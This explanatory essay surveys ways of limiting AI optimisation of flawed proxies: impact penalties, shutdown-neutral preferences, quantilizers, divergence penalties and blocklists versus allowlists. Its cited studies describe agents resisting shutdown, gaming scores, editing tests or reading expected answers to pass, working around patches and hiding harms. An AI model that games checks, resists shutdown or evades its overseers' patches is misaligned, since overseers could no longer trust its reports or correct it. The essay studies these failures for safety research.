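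A related danger is that the agent obstructs other people. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that takes control of the weather, or manipulates its own programmers, to keep the world as close as possible to how it would have been without the system. Again, stepwise inaction removes the most direct incentive, because the agent isn't penalized for changes that others cause. The agent might still benefit from making one large change now if that would reduce the penalties on many later actions.

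Arbital also argues that in a chaotic world, even a small action eventually moves every air molecule on Earth. If all actions have the maximum impact, the penalty can't distinguish between them. This is a serious problem for measures of physical change, but less serious for AUP, because a random change in next year's weather has little effect on what the agent can expect to achieve.

A harder problem is that doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee inside spills anyway, so a measure that uses inaction as its baseline doesn't penalise an agent for spilling it. In the server example, if the agent does nothing, the nightly clean-up destroys the files and there is no backup. Skipping the backup therefore has no impact by this measure, while AUP penalises the agent for saving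 the data. Arbital describes a version with two AI systems, each of which would finish the job if the other stopped, so each calculates that its own actions make no difference. Designers can choose a better default than inaction, such as following the road or making a backup, but they then need to know what is safe in each task, which the measure was meant to make unnecessary.

The calculation also depends on what the agent can observe. Grigorev's agent, which apparently mistook the destroy command for a removal of duplicates, would have given it too small a penalty. Outside overseers may catch such a mistake if they have better information. But if they all give the command the same score as the safe default, the penalty is zero, and raising λ makes no difference. A capable agent may also look for harmful plans that the measure misses, as it would with a list of forbidden actions.

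Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, listing a plan's largest effects so that people can review them before the agent acts. The measure would still have to detect the effects, but it would not have to separate good ones from bad ones, and it could be useful even with a poorly chosen weight.

### Having no preference about how long to run

An agent that earns reward for as long as it runs usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. AUP discourages this with a penalty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes that the agent leave some trajectories unranked against each other. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a condition called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), under which the agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length.

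Suppose the server agent will be switched off at noon unless it disables a timer, which would let it run until midnight. Under POST, it still prefers a productive morning to an idle one, and a productive full day to an idle one, but it has no preference between any morning and any full day.

Having no preference between the morning and the full day is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued both at 8, raising the full day's value to 8.1 would make it disable the timer. A POST agent has no preference between a morning worth 8 and a full day worth 8, 8.1 or 1,000. A single number per trajectory can't represent this, because the morning would need the same number as all three full days, yet the agent prefers some of those days to others.

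The paper describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this behaviour in gridworlds where they could collect coins and press buttons that delayed their shutdown. Their reward function gives an agent less reward for trajectories of a length it has already chosen often. They measured *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and *usefulness*, which compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length.

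Perfect neutrality is an odd target for safety because, with two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent delays its shutdown half the time. Thornley's supporters can reply that resisting shutdown in the real world takes effort. If disabling the timer reduces the agent's reward by one unit whether it ends up running until noon or until midnight, then leaving the timer alone gives a better result at each length. But POST only compares trajectories that the agent can be sure of. An agent that is unsure how long it will run also needs a rule for comparing gambles length by length to reach the same conclusion. The reply also doesn't apply if delaying shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

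Philosophers and economists object to incomplete preferences in general because they can lead an agent to make itself worse off. A POST agent might give up a full day worth 10 for a morning worth 8, since it has no preference between them, and then give up the morning for a full day worth 9, which it likes less than the day it started with. The agent can avoid this by remembering which options it has turned down and refusing anything worse, but then its choices depend on its history as well as its current options.

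POST also leaves the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length unchanged. If wiping the whole disk takes as many steps as clearing out the old files but earns more reward under the proxy objective, a POST agent will wipe the disk, though it won't resist being switched off afterwards.

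## Limiting how far the ranking is pursued

An impact penalty corrects a flawed proxy objective only where the agent or its overseers can detect the harm. Designers can also leave the flawed ranking unchanged and limit how strongly the agent optimizes for it.

### Why the top of the ranking is the least reliable part

A plan's score on a proxy objective is its true value plus an error, so a plan can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive. A huge error is unlikely to decide a comparison between two plans, but if an agent compares millions, a few will probably have huge positive errors and rank near the top. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan therefore also selects for large errors, and a better search finds larger ones.

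*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives some examples of such gaming. In the boat-racing game *Coastrunners*, an agent maximised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over instead. Among ordinary ways of racing or walking, though, a higher score presumably means better performance.

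Experience doesn't necessarily correct an error in the observed reward. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) points out that if the observed reward is much higher than the true one, the agent never sees anything that contradicts it.

### Choosing at random from the best fraction

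Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that uses a proxy without trusting its highest scores. It starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as those a human might take, each weighted by how likely the human is to take it. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

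Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. The kept actions have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make the total 1 again. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability.) So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, the expected harm is

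Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance is at most 0.1% at *q* = 0.1 and at most 1% at *q* = 0.01. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, and the bound holds however bad the proxy is. A maximiser has no such bound, because it always takes the action with the highest score, even if that action is catastrophic.

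Suppose the server's designers have 10,000 records of how administrators freed space. In 9,000 of them, the administrator deleted temporary files for a reward of 2. In 900, the administrator backed up the old files and deleted the originals for a reward of 8, and in another 99 they also compressed the backup for a reward of 9. In the remaining record, the administrator wiped the whole disk, which earns 100 on the proxy. In the last two columns, the true value is the average score minus the expected cost of a wipe.

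| Agent | Average score | Chance of a wipe | True value if a wipe costs 1,000 | True value if a wipe costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 2.6 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1% | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 9.9 | 1% | −0.1 | −90.1 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 100% | −900 | −9,900 |

At *q* = 0.1, the agent gets most of the benefit because good plans are fairly common among the records. Lowering *q* to 0.01 adds little benefit and makes a wipe ten times as likely. If a wipe costs 10,000, the designers do best to let the agent imitate the administrators and ignore the score. The essay *when to use quantilization* concludes more generally that a quantilizer beats an imitator only if some actions are both fairly common and much better than average.

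### What the guarantee assumes

Taylor also proved that no rule has a better guarantee than a quantilizer if the designers know only the average harm under the base distribution. Suppose a rule makes some action 50 times as likely as the base distribution does. All the harm might come from that action, so the rule might do 50 times as much harm. A designer who wants to limit the factor to 10 therefore can't make any action more than 10 times as likely. The highest-scoring rule within that limit starts with the best-ranked action and works down, multiplying each action's probability by 10 until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does.

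The choice has to be random for the same reason. An agent that instead maximises its score minus a penalty for how unusual the action is would usually settle on one action and take it every time. *When to use quantilization* notes that if the proxy overrates that action, the loss has no bound.

A guarantee about true value, rather than harm alone, also requires that the proxy not underrate actions by too much. Suppose administrators who clear temporary files often repair faults that the score doesn't count. These hidden benefits could offset serious hidden harms elsewhere in the records, so the average would look fine. The quantilizer might then discard the benefits and keep the harms. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If benefits can be arbitrarily large but harms can't, either imitation or maximisation has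 the best guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified games. People played each game to provide the base distribution, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the playthroughs with the highest proxy scores.

| Game | Proxy | What the designers wanted | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mountain Car* | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill | somewhat worse |
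| *Hopper* | forward lean | keep going and move forward | leaned forward and fell over | much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| *Video Pinball* | game score | score without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games, but beat imitation in only one. They did not do best in *Video Pinball*, although it was the only game where they had a useful guarantee. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents learned an approximation from a limited sample. At *q* = 0.01, the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games.

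### Many steps and many tasks

The bound weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule separately at each step. Each action can become up to 1/*q* times as likely, so a trajectory of *T* actions can become up to 1/*q*ᵀ times as likely.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires four particular actions in a row, and that a human takes each with a probability of 1 in 10. The human causes the catastrophe once in 10,000 runs. If each of those actions has the highest score at its step, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes all four and causes the catastrophe every time, even though none of the actions is particularly unusual for a human.

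The agent can keep the factor at 1/*q* by making one random choice at the start, among policies for the whole run. Carey treats the games this way, but it requires a base distribution over whole runs and a score for each. Alternatively, the designers could apply the rule at each step with a much larger *q*. Keeping the total factor at 10 over 25 steps would require *q* = 0.1^(1/25) ≈ 0.91, so the agent could rule out only the worst 9% of actions at each step.

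Separate tasks are less of a problem if a catastrophe in one doesn't depend on what happened in the others, because the risks then add up instead of multiplying. Even so, a 1% risk of catastrophe per task grows to about 63% over 100 tasks, while for a human whose risk per task is 1 in 10,000, it grows to about 1%.

### Where a safe base distribution comes from

Human behaviour is the obvious base distribution, but the usefulness of the bound depends on how well the designers know how often humans cause catastrophes. To be 95% confident that humans cause one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the designers would need about 30,000 independent runs without a catastrophe. At *q* = 0.01, they could then conclude only that the agent's risk is below 1%.

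The records may also leave out why a human's action was safe. An administrator might skip a backup because a colleague mentioned that a copy already exists. An agent that skips backups just as often, but without knowing whether a copy exists, will lose data more often than the administrators did. The base distribution therefore has to describe what happens when the agent acts this way with the information it has.

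Another problem arises if the people in the records were already pursuing the proxy. The discussion below *when to use quantilization* considers a school that hires a teacher at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed some threshold. This works if only a limited number of teachers coach for the test at the expense of real learning. If all the teachers do so as much as they can, the base distribution offers no protection.

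Critics also ask what stops a quantilizer from building a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if building one is very unlikely under the base distribution. This was perhaps more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, when administrators routinely start automated agents. A base distribution drawn from their work will include plenty of delegation.

The most serious limitation of quantilizers is that they are unlikely to find very rare plans, even excellent ones. Suppose a new cancer treatment would occur to one researcher in a billion. A quantilizer is unlikely to find it unless *q* is close to one in a billion, and at that setting a harmful plan can also become a billion times as likely. If the treatment and the harmful plan are equally rare and score equally well, no value of *q* makes the treatment more likely than the harmful plan. Quantilizers therefore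 suit tasks where doing somewhat better than a typical human is enough, such as clearing a disk, but not tasks that no human has managed.

### Cutting off the top as well

If the very highest scores are the most suspicious, the agent could avoid them too, for example by choosing at random from plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles. On the server, this would leave only the plan that earns 8, reducing the chance of a wipe from 0.1% to zero.

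But cutting off the top makes the guarantee slightly worse, because the agent now spreads its choices over 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%. An action can therefore become up to 11.1 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, rather than 10 times. If the harmful plans are at the 95th percentile, the cut makes them more likely. Taylor's bound holds wherever the harm is, so it doesn't improve when a designer guesses the location correctly.

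Excluding the top-ranked actions is a good idea if the designers have reason to think that most of the harm is among them. The tendency of high rankings to select for errors suggests that it is. Someone who knew exactly how errors were distributed could instead calculate the best percentile and have the agent always take the action there. But the best percentile can depend heavily on the rarest errors, which the designers know least about. If they are wrong about those errors, there is no bound on the risk from an agent that always takes the same action.

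### Best-of-*n* sampling

It is easy to build something close to a quantilizer with a language model, because a model trained to predict human text can generate samples of roughly human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. A simple version is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system generates *n* answers or plans, scores them, and uses the highest-scoring one.

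A harmful plan can win only if it is among the *n* samples. If its probability under the base model is *p*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*.

With *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *n* = 100, the chance is at most 1%, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Both bounds apply to a single choice. If the system picks the best of 100 actions at each of *T* steps, the factor for the whole trajectory can reach 100ᵀ.

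The compute needed for sampling also keeps *n* small. Making a one-in-a-billion plan likely to appear would take about a billion samples, whereas training can make the same plan common without the extra compute at each use.

### Staying within the data

Designers can also use the base distribution to restrict which actions an agent may take. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) first trains a model to imitate the behaviour in a dataset, then lets the agent choose only actions whose probability under that model is at least some threshold *p*. The agent maximises its learned reward within this set. The paper argues that rewards are unreliable for actions the data don't support, and that a smaller set of actions also makes training easier.

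The experiments used simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. The agent could adjust the imitator's action by at most a fixed amount in each dimension. On every dataset built for the experiments, the agent found a policy that outperformed the behaviour in the data.

With a threshold of 1%, an agent can never take an action that humans take once in 10,000 times, but it can take an action that humans take 2% of the time any number of times. The threshold therefore protects better than a quantilizer against strange actions, but worse against familiar actions that are harmful only when repeated or combined. It also rules out useful rare actions, including those that people need only in emergencies.

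### Penalising divergence from a base model

Developers commonly train language models with a softer version of the same idea. They reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model. The usual measure of the distance between the new policy π and the base π₀ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)].

The KL divergence of the new policy from the base model is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to take each action than the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the base model never takes, the divergence is infinite.

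If the agent maximises *R* − β · KL, its best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(*R*(*a*)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes answers above a certain reward more likely and the rest less likely. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates this threshold for rewards that follow a bell curve under the base model. Only the top 23% of answers become more likely when β is 0.1, the top 5% when β is 0.01, and the top 1% when β is 0.001.

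Limiting the policy's KL divergence from the base model resembles using a quantilizer, but the guarantee is much weaker. A quantilizer limits how much more likely *any* action can become, while a divergence limit only constrains an average over actions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and it raises a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe to at most 1%. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats can cause the catastrophe about 57% of the time if it otherwise behaves like the base model. With a divergence of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, a policy can cause it every time.

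### When the base model is a learned imitator

These figures assume that the designers know the base model's chance of catastrophe. In practice, the base model has learned to imitate humans from data, and it may give some probability to actions no human would take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can make the penalty ineffective.

Suppose the administrators never wipe a disk, but the imitator, because of its uncertainty, assigns a wipe a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that matches the imitator, and so wipes the disk in about 1 in 1,000 runs, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the administrators. Training fits the imitator's predictions to what humans do, but the imitator may still assign some probability to actions they would never take.

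The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the records can be altered by adding an instruction to find and carry out the plan with the highest reward once some event *E* happens, such as the disk becoming 99% full for the first time. If *E* has never happened, the records give no reason to prefer the original hypothesis to the altered one.

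The altered hypothesis loses weight only because its program is longer. If the instruction added 20 bits, the altered hypothesis would have at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one-millionth, of the original's weight. After *E*, an agent could switch to the reward-maximising plan for a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. It incurs this penalty once, however long it follows the plan. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version, in which the penalty depends on how simply a program can describe the event, the reward and a target for how much reward to collect, but not on how safely the humans behaved.

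More data helps very little. As the records grow, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The agent earned between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, depending on how positive the reply sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats per conversation in one group of runs and 20 in another.

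With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing as well. The teacher used much of the budget at the start. Once silence was an established pattern in the conversation, continuing it used very little more. With 10 nats, the teacher succeeded in staying silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

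A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make certain a conversation that had a one-in-22,000 chance of occurring. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was probably much further from human behaviour than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent a larger share of the time, even though its average divergence per token (a word or part of a word) was lower, so a developer who monitors only that average could miss the increase in silence.

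The experiment supports part of the theory. The agent exploited the imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern, but the resulting behaviour was silence, which is not catastrophic. The experiment did not test the claim that plans with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. It used one toy task and seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. The result fits earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who trained models on a proxy reward and found that the true reward eventually fell as the models diverged from their starting point. In the conference version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still described existing systems as too weak to show the theorised failure precisely.

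Their proposed remedy is the more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If administrators never wipe disks under one plausible hypothesis, the imitator gives wiping a disk a probability of zero. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

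As long as the true description of the humans is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. Limiting an agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from the humans. Requests for help also become rare over time. But the exact method is impossible to run, and Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate it efficiently. They suggest that training several models together might be a start, but hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same hypothesis. Even a perfect version would share the quantilizer's main limitation, since an agent that must stay close to human behaviour may be unable to use plans that no human would think of.

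## Why an optimiser works around a blocklist

Requiring an agent to stay close to human behaviour rules out many good plans, so designers may prefer to let it search freely and forbid whatever has gone wrong so far. This produces a *blocklist*, which allows everything except what it lists, unlike an *allowlist*, which permits only what it lists. A blocklist that covers 99% of the dangerous plans protects well against an agent that picks plans at random, but it may not protect at all against one that picks the highest-scoring plan.

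### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first the system tells jokes and does small favours. With more computing power it considers more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and penalise that, so the system plans to use cocaine instead. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts to design a new one. When they penalise all forcible drugging by machines, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After the last patch the system goes back to small favours and seems safe, until it becomes too capable for anyone to modify and finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

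Each patch in this story stops the system from using the plan it covers, but the replacement is about as bad because it scores well for the same reason. On the server, an agent that can't use the wipe command can cut every file to zero length, or move the files to a temporary folder that the server empties when it restarts. Both plans free nearly as much space as a wipe and lose the same data.

Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions:

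- The agent searches for whatever meets its goal, so if designers block one plan, it may find a similar one that meets the goal too.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to be sure that they have described every similar plan.
- The designers can't specify exactly what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe has too few moves for an optimiser to work around a blocklist. A designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them has the same effect. Chess is far too large to check like this, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting a chess program's definition of winning. A server administrator can't check every command an agent might run, and has no exact definition of the harm to prevent.

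The size of the domain matters in theory too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and others about *unhackable* proxies, meaning those for which no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If the agent can vary its policy continuously, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies equally. If it has only a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists under a mild condition. The theorems don't establish how much harm a hackable proxy will do, and knowing that an unhackable one exists doesn't help designers find it.

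### When an incomplete blocklist lowers the risk

Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans, 100 of them catastrophic, and a blocklist removes 99 of those 100. That leaves 9,901 plans. If the agent picks at random, the chance of catastrophe falls from 1% to 1 in 9,901, or about 0.01%.

A maximiser chooses the plan with the highest proxy score among those the blocklist allows. If the one catastrophic plan the list missed scores highest, the maximiser chooses it every time. If a plan's score is unrelated to its danger, the missed plan is no more likely to rank first than any other, so the maximiser's risk is also about 0.01%.

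A maximiser is safe exactly when the blocklist covers every catastrophic plan that ranks above the best safe plan it is still allowed to use. Blocking one plan is enough if it is the only catastrophic plan that ranks that high. If all 100 catastrophic plans do, a list of 99 fails because the agent can pick the one left out. The table is based on the assumption that the designers were equally likely to miss any of the 100.

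| Catastrophic plans that outrank the best safe plan | Maximiser's risk without a blocklist | Maximiser's risk with 99 of 100 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Real omissions are not random, because designers tend to miss the plans that nobody has thought of, and a better search finds more of those. Choosing plans with high scores also tends to select for errors in the proxy. The lower rows are therefore probably a better guide to a strong optimiser, and the upper rows to a weak one.

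A blocklist can also increase the risk if it includes safe plans by mistake, because the next plan after the best safe one may be catastrophic. A blocklist that contains only catastrophic plans can't make a maximiser switch from a safe plan to a catastrophic one.

Blocklists work much better on agents that don't maximise. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of the 9,901 plans has at most about a 0.1% chance of picking the catastrophic one, even if that plan ranks first. Without the blocklist, the chance of picking a catastrophic plan could be as high as 10%.

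The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the Arbital article, agrees that a system that maximises an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties looks doomed, but he sees this as a reason not to build one. If people can't define what they want, he argues, they need a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the article, suspects that advanced agents will end up maximising something over a rich domain anyway. He expects this even of Christiano's "approval agents", which choose the actions that a human overseer would rate most highly.

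Today's language models fall between these positions. Nobody writes an explicit goal into them, and they don't score 10,000 plans before they act. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so training is itself a search. Researchers can test Arbital's argument by closing the exploits that training finds and then continuing to train.

### What training finds after a patch

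In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found a powerful trick, swapping damaged warships with fuel tenders in the rear. The organisers changed the rules, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One was that a damaged ship could sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour. It separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. A blocklist can fail in both ways, because the agent may find an unlisted plan or a way to carry out a listed one.

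*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated patching on simulated regulations. Of its 72 environments, 32 recreated real rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A language model read the rules and the scoring system and proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the results. The instructions didn't mention loopholes. After each round of training, the researchers' system added a patch to the rules for every loophole the model had exploited. From then on, a strategy that violated the patch earned no reward.

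In one environment, the model had to reach a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's rules. Its strategy included buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, with only hand luggage because checked bags would continue to the final city. This single strategy used nine of the ten loopholes that the real rules had contained.

Across the 32 environments, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. The same model with a growing list of patches but no training found only 42.81%, which suggests that training contributed much of the model's ability to find new exploits. However, the model found 53.75% with neither training nor patches when it sampled a large number of strategies, which means many of the loopholes were easy to find even without training.

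Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, and the model kept finding loopholes, between 12 and 65 per environment. Most of the highest scores came early, but many later exploits used the patched mechanism in a form that the patch's wording still allowed. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by as much as 20 delayed the first exploit but barely changed how many loopholes the model found.

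This is close to what Arbital predicts, although language models simulated the institutions, wrote the patches and judged the matches. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. But many of the patches addressed an exploit's wording instead of its mechanism, so better patches might have held for longer.

Patching worked much better in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small coding model on 256 software tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests or reading the expected answers from a file. A hidden check, which had no effect on training, identified the solutions that passed without solving the problem. The researchers compared repairing the tasks before training with repairing them during training, as the model exploited them. They also tried copying each repair to similar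 tasks.

| Repairs | Tasks repaired | Cheating during training | Cheating on 64 new tasks with unfamiliar flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.90% | 26.17% |
| Before training | 9 | 37.19% | 29.49% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 0% |
| During training | 81 | 0.30% | 0% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% | 0% |

Repairing nine tasks achieved nothing, as Arbital's argument would suggest. After 192 repairs, 64 tasks were still open to cheating, but the model hardly ever cheated on them. A perfect maximiser would have exploited all 64, but a model in training learns only from what it tries. Lu and colleagues suggest that with three-quarters of the tasks repaired, cheating was no longer rewarded often enough for training to amplify it. An incomplete blocklist can therefore work against a learner with a limited search if it blocks enough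 exploits early on.

Starting the repairs late was much less effective. When the researchers began repairs on a model that had already learned to cheat, its cheating rate on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps because the repairs had removed the opportunities to cheat. But the model still cheated in about 86% of its attempts on 120 other, unrepaired tasks.

In a separate test, Lu and colleagues closed the known exploits in 32 tasks before training began. The model couldn't edit the tests or find the answers in a file, but each task had only two or three test cases. The model learned formulas that were correct for those cases and wrong in general. In one task, the examples used the inputs 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. The model returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The model cheated in 22.3% of its attempts, compared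 with 2.1% when an automated system added tests during training. All these results come from one small model, which the researchers had first trained on 3,000 examples of cheating to make exploits appear sooner.

Developers of larger systems also close exploits in rounds. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that retrieved finished solutions from a project's version history, build folders and duplicate source directories. These were among the leaks its developers removed. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had a separate agent attack the training tasks, and it found many exploits that their usual clean-up had missed. They patched the tasks and repeated the attack until the agent found nothing more. The tasks were then secure against that agent, but a model that improves during training may become better than it at finding exploits.

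Repeated attack and repair seems to work better in some domains than in others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that the method stopped every known attack on part of KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips. On Terminal Bench, which covers a wide range of command-line work, it reduced the success rate of documented exploits only from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%. This fits Arbital's condition about rich domains, though two benchmarks are not much evidence.

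Designers may also believe they have closed an exploit when they haven't. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked a language model's verdicts on whether new tests blocked known exploits. Running the code could settle 61 cases, and the model's verdict was wrong in 30 of them. Only one of seven tasks that the model reported as repaired had actually been repaired.

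### Learning a rule from the patches

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could treat its patches as examples of a more general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owners forbid that, then it breaks a blue one and they forbid that too. If the robot follows these patches literally, it will move on to red vases, but if it generalises from them, it might stop breaking vases altogether.

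This should work when the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours. But "don't do anything that makes the owners write another patch" is also a simple rule that fits the patches. A robot that learned this rule could break a vase and hide the pieces. According to Arbital, it is also doubtful that any set of human-written examples would cover everything people care about.

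*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a system that generalises from corrections in a similar way. It trains an agent on a flawed proxy reward, then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which doesn't have to be very good. A judge picks the better trajectory in each pair. A neural network learns a correction to the proxy from these choices, mainly by lowering the reward for steps in the rejected trajectories. The agent then trains on the corrected proxy, and the cycle repeats. The network also adjusts the reward for similar steps, so nobody has to list them.

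The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld. In the traffic simulation, an agent rewarded for average speed had used self-driving cars to block a slip road, so no other vehicles could join the motorway. After the corrections, the agents in all four environments outperformed the reference policy, and by the end the method matched or beat every alternative tried.

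The judge in these experiments was a program with access to the true reward, so human judges might do worse. In the insulin task, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests that further optimisation can exploit gaps in a learned correction too. Like any penalty learned from experience, the correction also comes too late to prevent a first catastrophe outside a simulator.

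### Listing what is allowed

Arbital concludes that agents should choose among strategies that people have actively approved. Leaving a good plan off such an allowlist only makes the agent less useful, but leaving a dangerous plan off a blocklist lets the agent use it. An allowlist also keeps working as the agent's search improves, because newly discovered plans stay blocked until people approve them, while a blocklist permits them by default.

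Allowlists can still contain mistakes. Suppose the designers approve 500 of the 10,000 plans, and one of the 500 is catastrophic. If that plan has the highest score of the 500, a maximiser will always choose it. But the designers have only 500 plans to check, and they know which ones they are. They still have to decide how broad each entry should be. "Free up disk space" would permit wiping the disk, while a list of exact commands would leave out most of what an administrator does.

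*Worrying about the Vase* (2018) proposes listing permitted changes to the world instead of permitted plans. Turner wrote it as TurnTrout, before he developed AUP, the impact measure based on auxiliary goals. The agent it describes divides its surroundings into objects and estimates what each one is. It learns from examples which changes are acceptable, and for any other change it incurs a penalty in proportion to how far its estimates shift. If an object goes from 95% likely to be a vase to 5%, the penalty is 0.9 times some weight. Permission to turn shards into a vase does not include permission to turn a vase into shards. Since the method only adds a penalty, it is strictly speaking a form of re-ranking.

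Turner tested an allowlist in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly and were not told to avoid breaking things. With a reasonable amount of sensor noise, the agent with the allowlist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. So the agent can avoid harms that nobody has listed, at least when the simulator already divides the world into the right objects.

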